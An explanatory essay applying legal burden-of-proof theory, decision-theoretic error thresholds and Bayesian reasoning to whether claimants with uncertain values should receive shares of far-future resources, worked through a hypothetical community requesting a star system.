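# Presuming Inclusion or Exclusion: Which Value Systems May Share in the Long-Term Future

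## What does it mean to presume a value system in or out?

Presumptions of inclusion and exclusion are opposite default rules for dividing the resources of the far future among people and groups whose values conflict. The default matters when nobody knows whether a claimant's values are dangerous. Under a presumption of inclusion, the claimant receives a share unless someone shows that its values are abhorrent. Under a presumption of exclusion, it receives no share until someone shows that its values are benign. These names are used here for convenience, since most writers usually ask instead who should take part in humanity's collective moral deliberation, or whose values a powerful AI system should serve.

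Suppose a community of 40,000 people asks for the sole use of a star system 300 light-years away. Its members want to live and raise their children there under their founder's law. Two people who left the community describe cruel punishments. Those who stayed deny this and point to thirty years on Earth without trouble. No one knows how the community would behave with a star's whole energy output and no neighbours, and a report from an inspector there would take 300 years to come back.

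The community is the claimant, the party that asks for a share of future resources to use according to a value system. A value system is a reasonably stable set of aims and moral views that would guide how its holder uses resources. The holder may be a person, a group or an artificial agent. The deciding body is the institution or procedure that determines which claimants receive a share, such as a parliament, a treaty conference or a vote of everyone alive.

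A value system is abhorrent if giving it a share would do serious harm that its other effects do not make up for, and benign otherwise. People disagree about which value systems are abhorrent. If the community devoted its star to a ten-thousand-year chant, most people would call that harmless, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible, might call it a grave waste.

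*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on dogmatic and violent ideologies, discusses both neighbouring questions. On collective deliberation, it treats equal representation for all living humans as the natural starting point, then gives reasons to doubt that the case for including everyone extends to fanatics. On AI, it distinguishes systems that follow a user's present wishes, systems that follow fixed principles, and systems that follow extrapolated values, meaning what a person would want after learning more and reflecting longer. The best-known proposal based on extrapolated values is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). However, taking part in deliberation does not guarantee a share of resources. The essay notes that a system of governance can include many views and still restrict which outcomes it allows, so a deciding body could let the community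 join the debate but refuse it the star.

### Why the future might come in shares

Nobody would need a rule about shares if everyone came to want the same future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Much of today's moral agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their goals more precisely, a life designed for the most pleasure will look less and less like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Superintelligent advisers would correct factual errors, but people who start from different moral views and trust different methods of reflection could still reach different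 conclusions.

The comparison with walking is persuasive only if nothing pulls the walkers towards a common point. Someone who believes that people who reflect carefully tend to find moral truth will expect fewer rival claimants. Forethought's essay predicts partial agreement at best. If only a narrow range of futures would count as very good, it considers some form of trade or compromise the most likely way to reach one.

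In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes a bargain between Victoria, who is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and both count the result as a gain. Ord calls an exchange that each party regards as an improvement by its own moral view "pure" moral trade. He also uses "moral trade" more widely, for instance when a vegetarian pays other people to stop eating meat. For most of the essay he measures the gains only by the parties' own views, and he leaves the question of whether a trade might be bad for outsiders to the end. A deciding body should consider outsiders first, because a bargain can please both parties and still give resources to someone who will use them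 to hurt a third party.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives a numerical example of a larger bargain. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, suffering included. Animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning control of the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of competing is 50. The welfarists then offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and to keep some copies of everything. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory. The compromise would give each side 60 for certain, rather than an expected 50.

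The gain exists because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first and loses little by conceding the rest. For some values, sharing brings no such gain. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With all the available matter, M, it could produce a value of M². An even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to it, while a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², or M²/4. The agent would rather gamble than share, though Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

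A welfarist might well find the ecologists' wilderness abhorrent because of the suffering in it, but would still gain from the deal. Tomasik explains that such bargains depend on power, and each side's share reflects its chance of winning a fight. A faction with enough ships and weapons takes part whatever others think of its values, so a presumption matters only for claimants that need someone's permission, like the community in the example.

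Factions that agree to share could each take a separate part of the universe, or they could send one agreed mixture everywhere. Tomasik thinks this is easiest to settle before the first self-copying probes leave, because negotiation and supervision become so slow afterwards. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre.

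Scarcity is a smaller problem. Tomasik puts the number of stars in the Milky Way alone at perhaps 100 to 400 billion, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* remarks that some frugal people, thinking only of themselves, might be content with a single solar system. Granting the community its star would leave almost as much for everyone else, but the deciding body worries about what would happen there.

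### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever default it follows, the deciding body can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Values in fact benign | Values in fact abhorrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Share granted** | Correct inclusion | Wrongful inclusion |
| **Share refused** | Wrongful exclusion | Correct exclusion |

How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the proportion of all claimants whose values are in fact abhorrent. How much the errors matter depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm done by one wrongful inclusion divided by the harm done by one wrongful exclusion. If the deciding body thinks it ten times as bad to hand a star to torturers as to refuse one to a harmless community, the ratio is 10. Both kinds of error are worse under lock-in, a state in which nobody can change an arrangement of power or values. A wrongful grant or refusal is a much smaller mistake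 if the deciding body can reverse it next year than if it can never do so.

### A rule for acting

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. The burden determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. A presumption of inclusion puts the burden on whoever objects to the claimant, and a presumption of exclusion puts it on the claimant.

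The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit explained how such rules work in "On Presumption" (1983). *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* gives her formula as pres(P, Q), meaning that the fact P raises a presumption of Q. Anyone subject to the rule who finds that P holds must "proceed as if q were true" unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that it is false. She called this last condition the rebuttal clause. In the presumption of death, for example, P is that a person has been missing without word for a set period, traditionally seven years, and Q is that the person is dead. A court can then let the heirs inherit even if the judge is not sure that the person has died. If the person turns up alive, the presumption no longer holds.

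In the case of the star system, P is that the community has made a request and the evidence about it is inconclusive. The same P has to support Q under either default, whether Q is "its values are benign" or "its values are abhorrent". Seven years of silence is real evidence of death, but a request for a remote star is hardly evidence either way, since people seek privacy for good reasons and bad. The choice between the two defaults must therefore rest mostly on the base rate and on how bad each error would be.

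A deciding body, then, can consistently choose either default whatever it believes about the community. It might believe that 98 of every 100 claimants are benign and still presume exclusion because it fears the other two. Another body might believe that half of them are abhorrent and still presume inclusion because it considers refusal without proof unjust.

Ullmann-Margalit justified presumptions in two steps. The first is to show that people need some presumption because they must act before they finish deliberating. The second is to show why they should adopt this presumption rather than its opposite, where both likelihood and moral values count.

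A deciding body cannot avoid a presumption by waiting until it knows more. A trial has to finish, whereas a decision about the far future could apparently wait, since the star will still be there in a thousand years. But for as long as the body waits, the effect on the community is the same as refusal, so the body is applying the presumption of exclusion whether or not it chose to.

Choosing between a presumption and its opposite raises a different difficulty. In a passage from 2000, reproduced as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, Ullmann-Margalit wrote that to defend a presumption is to defend the belief that following it will bring better results "in the long run" than following its antithesis. Her example was a presumption in favour of having more knowledge. Criminal courts have a long run because they hear case after case, and higher courts can correct some of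 the errors. But the far future might be divided through a few very large grants, some of them permanent. The rebuttal clause also loses much of its worth if the decisive evidence arrives 300 years after the event.

Even a deciding body that weighed everything about each claimant afresh would need a default for cases in which the evidence ran out. In *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) grants that case-by-case judgement would generally be best if it imposed no burden. Because it does, people settle on rules or presumptions in advance, trying to keep down the sum of the burdens of deciding and the harms of deciding wrongly. A presumption should lead to fewer mistakes than a rigid rule, because it yields to contrary evidence. Sunstein warns against taking "sum" too literally, since an official's time and a wrong done to someone can't be compared on any simple scale.

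### Three jobs of a default

At its narrowest, a default settles only those cases. When the stories of former members and the denials of current ones cancel out, the deciding body still has to give an answer, so it follows the default.

A default can also raise or lower the standard of proof, which usually makes far more difference. Suppose the deciding body estimates the probability that a claimant's values are abhorrent. If the standard is "more likely than not" under both defaults, a body that presumes inclusion refuses claimants above 50 per cent, and a body that presumes exclusion accepts claimants below 50 per cent, so the two disagree only about a claimant at exactly 50. If the standard is 95 per cent instead, the first body accepts everyone below 95 per cent and the second accepts only those at 5 per cent or less, so they disagree about every claimant in between.

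Knowing whether a body presumes inclusion or exclusion therefore tells us little about how strict it is unless we also know its standard. A body that presumes inclusion but refuses anyone it considers more than 20 per cent likely to be abhorrent is stricter than one that presumes exclusion but accepts anyone below 40 per cent. The effect of a presumption also depends on the base rate. If only one claimant in fifty is abhorrent, a complete stranger has a 2 per cent chance of being abhorrent and would pass even the 95 per cent standard without offering any evidence. In that case, a presumption of exclusion has an effect only if the body requires evidence about the particular claimant and does not accept general statistics instead.

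The remaining job of a presumption is to settle who must produce the evidence and pay for it. Someone has to trace the people who left the community, translate its founder's writings and visit its schools. If the claimant must do this, a poor community with harmless values may be excluded because it cannot afford the inquiry. A deciding body can separate this job from the others, for example by presuming inclusion but requiring the community to open its records at its own expense.

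A presumption of inclusion leaves objectors to make the case for exclusion, so it depends on someone being able to object. Much past moral progress, as Forethought observes, came about because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Some possible future victims could not do so, because they do not yet exist or because they are digital minds designed never to complain. The children of the star system, for example, stand to suffer most from a wrongful inclusion, but they cannot hire an investigator before they are born. A body that presumes inclusion may therefore have to appoint and pay someone to make the case against the claimant, as states do with public prosecutors.

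## What does each default do to the number of errors?

To see how the two defaults differ, consider a hypothetical case in which investigators have reported to the deciding body on 1,000 claimants. Of these, 50 are abhorrent and 950 are benign, though nobody knows this. Each report is damning, unclear or clearing.

| | Damning report | Unclear report | Clearing report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
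| **Abhorrent claimants** | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| **Benign claimants** | 19 | 456 | 475 | 950 |
| **All claimants** | 39 | 481 | 480 | 1,000 |

Under either default, the body refuses the 39 claimants with damning reports and admits the 480 with clearing ones. In the first group it wrongly refuses 19 benign claimants, perhaps because bitter former members lied about them. In the second it wrongly admits 5 abhorrent ones, perhaps because they hid their plans well. The defaults differ only over the 481 unclear cases, including the community that wants a star to itself.

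If the body presumes inclusion, it admits all 481 in the unclear group. It then makes 30 wrongful inclusions, 25 from the unclear group and 5 from the cleared group, and 19 wrongful exclusions. If it presumes exclusion, it refuses all 481 and makes 5 wrongful inclusions and 475 wrongful exclusions. Switching from inclusion to exclusion therefore prevents 25 wrongful inclusions but adds 456 wrongful exclusions.

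Presuming inclusion leads to far fewer errors than presuming exclusion, 49 against 480. But judged only by the number of errors, the investigators are almost worthless, since a body that admitted everyone without reading any reports would make only 50. Anyone who thinks one kind of error is worse than the other also has to consider how bad each kind is.

### When refusal costs less

Take the cost of one wrongful exclusion as 1, so that one wrongful inclusion costs r, the cost ratio. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a particular claimant is abhorrent. Admitting the claimant is a mistake only if it is abhorrent, so the expected cost of admitting it is p × r. Refusing it is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of refusing it is (1 − p) × 1. Refusal is the less costly choice when

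pr > 1 − p.

Adding p to both sides gives p(1 + r) > 1, and therefore

p > 1/(1 + r).

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1, and the body should refuse anyone who is more likely than not to be abhorrent. If a wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The legal scholar John Kaplan published this argument about criminal trials in 1968. *The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) sets out its steps. The jury compares the expected harm of convicting an innocent person with that of acquitting a guilty one. It should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting someone guilty and Di is the harm of convicting someone innocent. Conviction corresponds to refusing a share, and guilt to being abhorrent, so Dg/Di is the same as r.

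The best-known value for the ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when they are more than 10/11 sure, or about 91 per cent. If wrongly excluding someone from a share of the future is likewise ten times as bad as wrongly including them, r is 1/10, and the body should admit everyone whose probability of being abhorrent is below 91 per cent. Judges give similar figures. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) quotes Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, who reported that judges who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt generally choose one between 0.75 and 0.95, which implies a value of r between 1/3 and 1/19.

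By contrast, someone who fears lock-in may think it worth refusing 99 harmless communities to keep one group of torturers away from a star. For that person, r is 99 and the threshold is 1 per cent.

Most trials concern past acts, but the deciding body must predict what a claimant would do. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, applies decision theory to cases in which a court imposes a sanction because of what a person may do later. The algebra is the same whether p is the probability of a past or a future act, but p is much harder to estimate for a future act.

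### The range in which a default matters

Of the 39 claimants with damning reports, 20 are abhorrent, so each has about a 51 per cent probability of being abhorrent. Investigators wrongly condemn only one benign claimant in fifty, but there are so many benign claimants that these mistakes account for nearly half of the damning reports. The probability is 5.2 per cent for a claimant with an unclear report (25 out of 481) and 1.04 per cent for one who was cleared (5 out of 480).

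The better default depends on how the 5.2 per cent compares with the threshold. The two are equal when r is 456/25, or about 18. The body does better to admit the unclear claimants if r is lower than that, and to refuse them if it is higher. The table gives the total harm from errors under four policies, counting each wrongful exclusion as one unit.

| Policy | Wrongful inclusions | Wrongful exclusions | Cost if r = 1/10 | Cost if r = 10 | Cost if r = 30 | Cost if r = 99 |
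|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 50 | 0 | **5** | 500 | 1,500 | 4,950 |
| Presume inclusion | 30 | 19 | 22 | **319** | 919 | 2,989 |
| Presume exclusion | 5 | 475 | 475.5 | 525 | **625** | 970 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | **950** |

Neither default is best when r is very low or very high. With Blackstone's ratio, the body should admit even claimants with damning reports, because their 51 per cent chance of being abhorrent is far below the 91 per cent threshold for refusal. When r is 99, it should refuse even those with clearing reports, because their 1.04 per cent chance is just above the threshold of 1 per cent. Presuming inclusion is best when r is between 0.95 and about 18, and presuming exclusion is best between about 18 and 95. Outside those limits, the reports are not reliable enough to justify any exceptions, so the body has no reason to investigate.

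The break-even value of 18 for r depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants are abhorrent and the investigators are as accurate as before, 100 abhorrent and 384 benign claimants have unclear reports. The break-even value is then 384/100, or 3.84. A body that thinks wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful exclusion should therefore presume inclusion if 5% of claimants are abhorrent, but exclusion if 20% are.

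Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains why. Friedman's *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds* states it in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the proposition were true than if it were false. With 50 abhorrent claimants, the odds that a stranger is abhorrent are 1 to 19. An unclear report comes back for 50 per cent of abhorrent claimants and 48 per cent of benign ones, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.04. After an unclear report the odds are about 1 to 18, so the body still has to rely almost entirely on the base rate.

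Better investigators would therefore barely change the break-even value. Suppose they correctly settle most of the doubtful cases, so that only 10 per cent of each group remains unclear. That leaves 5 abhorrent and 95 benign claimants in doubt, which gives a break-even value of 19. But the choice of default now affects 100 claimants instead of 481. Under a presumption of inclusion, wrongful inclusions fall from 30 to 10, while wrongful exclusions stay at 19. Under a presumption of exclusion, wrongful exclusions fall from 475 to 114, while wrongful inclusions stay at 5.

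The errors that remain unchanged come from reports that were clear but wrong. To reduce them, the investigators would have to catch more liars, both those who slander harmless communities and those who conceal cruel ones. Only better evidence of this kind can reduce both sorts of error at once, because changing the default exchanges one sort for the other, at a rate of about 18 to 1 in the original example.

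### Ten times as bad does not mean ten times as rare

A body with a cost ratio of 10 will not necessarily make ten wrongful exclusions for every wrongful inclusion. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) showed that lawyers had often wrongly assumed the equivalent about juries. A conviction threshold of 91 per cent can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent.

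Suppose a prosecutor brings 1,000 cases, and in each one the evidence makes guilt 92 per cent likely. Jurors who follow the 91 per cent threshold convict every defendant. About 80 innocent people go to prison and no guilty person goes free, even though every juror believes that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one.

Something similar happens with the claimants. If r is 10 and 50 claimants are abhorrent, the best policy is to presume inclusion, which produces 30 wrongful inclusions and 19 wrongful exclusions, so the body makes more of the errors it considers worse. If 200 are abhorrent, the best policy is to presume exclusion, which produces 20 wrongful inclusions and 400 wrongful exclusions. The body's values are the same in both cases, but the errors go from about three wrongful inclusions for every two wrongful exclusions to one for every twenty. An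 observer could not tell from the errors alone how bad the body thought each kind was.

DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is to aim for a particular ratio of errors. The example with 50 abhorrent claimants supports this. A body that had made 30 wrongful inclusions and 19 wrongful exclusions, and wanted ten wrongful exclusions for each wrongful inclusion, could reach its target by refusing another 281 benign claimants, without keeping out any more abhorrent ones. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012), also calls it ill-conceived to set the standard of proof by Blackstone's ratio of errors.

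Blackstone's maxim can still be useful as a statement of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, collect similar ratios from American courts and use them to calculate how certain a juror should be. Their method works only if the judges were describing how bad each error is, not how often they wanted it to happen. DeKay finds that the US Supreme Court has usually distinguished the two. In a 1970 case, Justice John Harlan wrote that a lower standard of proof would mean more convictions of the innocent and fewer acquittals of the guilty, and that the choice of standard should reflect how much harm each error does. DeKay points out that Harlan was not arguing for many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions, though some commentators read him that way.

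### What happens to a refused share

When the deciding body refuses the community its star, somebody else can use it. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* (2012) contrast criminal cases with civil ones. A criminal court that lacks proof can punish no one. After an accident, however, someone has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim. Dividing resources is more like the civil case, because refusing them to one party also grants them to others.

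The loss from a wrongful exclusion is therefore only the difference between the value the claimant would have produced and the value the new owners produce. Suppose that, with the same share, a benign claimant would produce 10 units of value, an abhorrent one would do 50 units of harm, and the galaxy's other inhabitants would produce 8 units of value. If a refused share vanished, the loss would be 10 units from a wrongful exclusion and 50 from a wrongful inclusion, so r would be 5. Because the share passes to others, the loss from a wrongful exclusion is only 2 units. The loss from a wrongful inclusion is 58, which is the 50 units of harm plus the 8 units that others would have produced. This raises r from 5 to 29, enough to change the original example from a case for presuming inclusion to one for presuming exclusion.

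This calculation leaves out any wrong done to the claimant itself. The members of a harmless community may have a right to a share, or may suffer from the refusal in a way that a stranger's good use of the star does nothing to repair. If that loss is worth 3 units, a wrongful exclusion costs 5, r falls to 11.6, and the body should presume inclusion again. In general,

r = (h + w)/(v − w + j),

where h is the harm an abhorrent claimant would do, w the value that others would produce with the share, v the value that a benign claimant would produce, and j the separate wrong of refusing someone harmless.

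People who disagree about values will disagree about w. To the community, a star in the hands of strangers may be worth nothing, while a classical utilitarian may prefer that the strangers fill it with happy lives. People who already have plenty of stars may also do little with one more, in which case w is close to zero and refusing a share is almost equivalent to destroying it. The new owners may also include undetected abhorrent groups, which lowers w further.

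Suppose the body divides a fixed stock of resources equally among everyone it admits. In the original example, if it presumes inclusion, 30 of the 961 claimants it admits are abhorrent, and they hold about 3.1 per cent of the resources. If it presumes exclusion, 5 of the 480 it admits are abhorrent, and they hold about 1 per cent. Presuming exclusion therefore cuts the number of wrongful inclusions by five-sixths, but it cuts the resources held by abhorrent claimants by only two-thirds, because half as many claimants are admitted and each share is twice as large.

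Kaplan's formula counted only the harm from the two kinds of error, and several critics objected that correct verdicts can also differ in value. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, gives a general formula with a value for each of the four possible outcomes, then defends Kaplan's simpler version for criminal trials. If the court cares only about giving people the punishment they deserve, acquitting the innocent and convicting the guilty are both perfectly just, so neither does any harm. That defence does not apply to resources, because admitting a harmless community and refusing a cruel one leave the galaxy in very different states. The deciding body should instead compare each error with the correct decision about the same claimant, as the calculation with 10, 8 and 50 units does. Kaplow, in *Burden of Proof*, observes that doctors reason in much the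 same way. Before they decide how sure to be of a diagnosis, they weigh how much the treatment would help patients who need it against how much it would harm those who do not.

If others would do so much more with the share that w exceeds v + j, the body loses nothing by refusing even a claimant it knows to be benign, and the threshold has no meaning. DeKay notes that Kaplan had seen the same oddity in trials, where a jury that thought it better to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit one would convict regardless of guilt. Most people would deny that an efficient neighbour may take everything from a less efficient one, so they must believe that j is often large.

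### Does a good Bayesian need a presumption?

A Bayesian, who starts with a probability called a prior and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, may object that the deciding body needs no presumption. It should instead estimate p for each claimant, settle on r, and compare p with 1/(1 + r). It would admit the community that wants the star if r were 10 and refuse it if r were 30.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, support much of this objection. In their example, a man whose ladder is too short to clean the gutters should not climb someone else's without good evidence that it is safe, because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters. But a driver who is late for an appointment needs no more evidence to turn left at a fork in the road than to turn right, because either mistake would be equally bad. They conclude that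 we should demand more evidence for one side than for the other only when the expected harms and benefits are unequal. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, similarly argue that people need a threshold when they have to act, but often not when they are only adjusting their beliefs.

The objection is correct for a body that has a reliable base rate, an agreed cost ratio and a supply of evidence that does not depend on its own rules. For that body, "presumption of inclusion" is just a name for how it treats unclear claimants when r is below 18. But a real body might lack all three.

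Without a reliable base rate, the deciding body has no obvious prior to start from, and a small difference in the prior can change the verdict. In Günther's example, where the threshold for conviction is 90 per cent, the evidence brings the probability of guilt to 91 per cent with a prior of 0.13, but to only 84 per cent with a prior of 0.12. Posner suggests that an unbiased court should start from even odds, but Friedman objects that a proposition does not become as likely as not just because somebody has stated it. Even odds also depend on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knows only that an urn contains red and blue balls might put the chance of drawing red at one half, but by the same reasoning would have to say one third after learning that there were two shades of blue. The deciding body would have the same problem if it divided benign claimants into the merely harmless and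 the actively good.

With r at 10, a body that started at even odds would refuse all 1,000 claimants in the example. A clearing report is five times as likely for a benign claimant as for an abhorrent one, so the body would still think a cleared claimant about 17 per cent likely to be abhorrent, which is above its threshold of 9 per cent.

A presumption might solve this problem by fixing the prior. The Supreme Court of Connecticut assumed in *State v. Skipper* (1994) that the presumption of innocence would have to do this. It rejected a Bayesian calculation of paternity in a criminal case because it thought the presumption would require a prior of zero, which no evidence could raise. *On Rational Jurisprudence* replies that the court confused a belief with a decision. Jurors can presume innocence and still think guilt quite possible, as long as they would not convict without hearing testimony.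 Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, agrees that the presumption is about what the prosecution has proved rather than what jurors believe.

Günther proposes a less drastic prior, equal to 1 minus the threshold. If jurors need to be 90 per cent sure before they convict, they should start by thinking the defendant 10 per cent likely to be guilty. The evidence must then be more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. This is a coherent way to protect defendants, but it counts the same worry twice, first to raise the threshold and then to lower the prior. Günther applies it only to thresholds above one half. If the deciding body copied the method with r at 30, its threshold would be about 3 per cent and its prior about 97 per cent, so it would assume that almost every stranger was abhorrent merely because abhorrent strangers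 would do great harm.

A reader who commented on Laudan's essay recommends keeping the prior separate from the losses. The prior should reflect only what we know about the facts before seeing the evidence, and the losses should reflect how bad we think each mistake would be. The same reader warns against counting evidence twice. If jurors think a defendant is probably guilty because of the indictment, they cannot fairly use the evidence behind the indictment to raise their estimate again. The deciding body would make this mistake if it started with the high base rate among communities that have attracted complaints and then treated those complaints as new evidence.

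Requiring the deciding body to be Bayesian does not settle which prior it should use, and it rules out almost no behaviour. *On Rational Jurisprudence* proves that if a juror would acquit after hearing no testimony but would convict after hearing some, a Bayesian model with a threshold can reproduce all of that juror's verdicts. Because witnesses can lie or make mistakes, any testimony is compatible with both guilt and innocence, so one can choose probabilities that fit whatever the juror does. Even a juror who convicts whenever two witnesses appear, regardless of what they say, counts as Bayesian. A deciding body that refused every community with two critics could defend itself in the same way.

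A default can also keep the cost ratio, r, the same for every claimant. Ligertwood describes a defendant accused of burglary in a district that has suffered many similar crimes. If the defendant committed them all, an acquittal would be very harmful. If not, a conviction might seem to do little harm, because the defendant is unemployed, supports no family and already has a bad reputation. A jury that recalculated the costs in each case might convict on slight evidence. Ligertwood objects that criminal law has never allowed this. A deciding body that recalculated r for each claimant could treat a small, poor and unpopular community in the same way, reasoning that few people would miss it.

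One answer is to set the relative weight of the two errors beforehand, for everyone. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), argues that mathematical methods conflict too deeply with other values for general use in trials. But in a passage DeKay quotes, Tribe says that if anyone used a model like Kaplan's, it should be the lawmaker who sets standards for the whole system rather than the jury in a single case. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), holding that the parties must know at the outset how a court will divide the risk of error between them. A lawmaker can follow this advice and still reason as a Bayesian by choosing a default from the best available base rate and error weights, then forbidding officials to recalculate for claimants they dislike.

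The remaining difficulty is the supply of evidence, since a default can also determine who must produce it. Aijaz and colleagues call this duty a dialectical burden. They think it often makes sense to place it on one side, even when everyone wants only the truth, because doing so makes an inquiry more efficient. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which side should bear it. The choice can change the probabilities, since a community that will lose its star by staying silent has a reason to let outsiders examine it.

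## Why do criminal courts presume innocence, and do the reasons carry over?

The presumption of innocence is the best-known default in law, and it works much like a presumption of inclusion, because people accused of a crime keep their freedom unless somebody proves them guilty. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the British judge Viscount Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law and said that a court must acquit if a reasonable doubt remains at the end of the case. Roberts (2020), in *Presumptuous or pluralistic presumptions of innocence?*, notes that lawyers often use "presumption of innocence" to mean just these two rules, on the burden and standard of proof.

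A parliament can reverse the burden of proof (Australian Law Reform Commission, *A common law principle*, 2014), so anyone who wants to keep the two rules, or use them for another purpose, needs reasons. Lawyers have offered several, some of which apply much better than others to claimants to the far future.

### Ten guilty people for one innocent

The usual reason for presuming innocence is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one in the 1760s. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997) collects many other proposed figures, from Abraham's bargaining with God over Sodom to the 5,000 to one favoured by a former British police superintendent. The table lists a few, and its last column applies the threshold formula to each, on the assumption that the figure measures how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal.

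| Writer | Guilty people who should escape to spare one innocent | How sure a court must be to convict |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | 83.3% |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 90.9% |
| John Fortescue, 1471 | 20 | 95.2% |
| Thomas Starkie, 1824 | 99 | 99.0% |
| Benjamin Franklin, 18th century | 100 | 99.0% |
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Nobody seems to have calculated any of these numbers. Blackstone's is twice Hale's, even though Hale, like Fortescue and Maimonides, was writing about executions and Blackstone was writing about suffering in general. Maimonides did give a reason for his number. He feared that judges who convicted on anything less than certainty would accept weaker and weaker proof, until they were convicting people on a whim. A deciding body might likewise go from refusing torturers to refusing anyone it found distasteful.

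The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained that writers competed for public applause by demanding more and more certainty of guilt, until no court could punish anyone. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen compared Blackstone's maxim to giving soldiers bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. Stephen thought everything depended on "what the guilty men have been doing".

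Stephen's objection is especially serious for value systems. A thief who escapes conviction may steal again, but an abhorrent community that controlled a star could torture people for millions of years. Because harm varies so much more among abhorrent value systems than among ordinary criminals, a ratio borrowed from the courts is a poor guide to the cost ratio.

The history of the maxim gives another reason for caution. According to *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (Epps, 2015), it became prominent mainly because death was the only penalty for many crimes in Blackstone's time and earlier. An execution can't be undone, so fear of irreversible mistakes favoured the accused. In the case of the community that wants a star 300 light-years away, the same fear favours exclusion, because a grant would be harder to undo than a refusal. The deciding body could reconsider a refusal the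 next year, unless someone else had settled the star by then, but after a grant the first reports of cruelty would be three centuries old when they arrived.

In a trial, one error can also lead to the other. If a crime took place, convicting the wrong person leaves the culprit free, because the police stop looking. Someone who thinks a guilty person's freedom is exactly as bad as an innocent person's imprisonment should therefore consider a wrongful conviction twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, since it involves both. This reason does not carry over to claimants, because refusing a harmless community its star does not leave a cruel one free.

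### Do most people agree with Blackstone?

American law relies on jurors to protect the innocent, but most Americans do not share Blackstone's view. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) draws on national surveys of more than 12,000 people. A majority rated convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought acquitting the guilty was worse. *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, Garrett's research centre at Duke University, puts the majority at 63 per cent. Democrats, Republicans and Independents mostly agreed.

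These attitudes affect verdicts. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's experiments, two groups saw the same evidence. Of the people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals, 58 per cent voted to convict, compared with 25 per cent of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions.

People's answers also depend on the options they have. Bastian, in *Aversion to Error*, reports that when the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, made people say which error was worse, 75 per cent chose convicting the innocent. Many Americans therefore seem to lean towards protecting the innocent, but only slightly, since they call the errors equal when they can, and a slight preference is much weaker than a ratio of ten to one.

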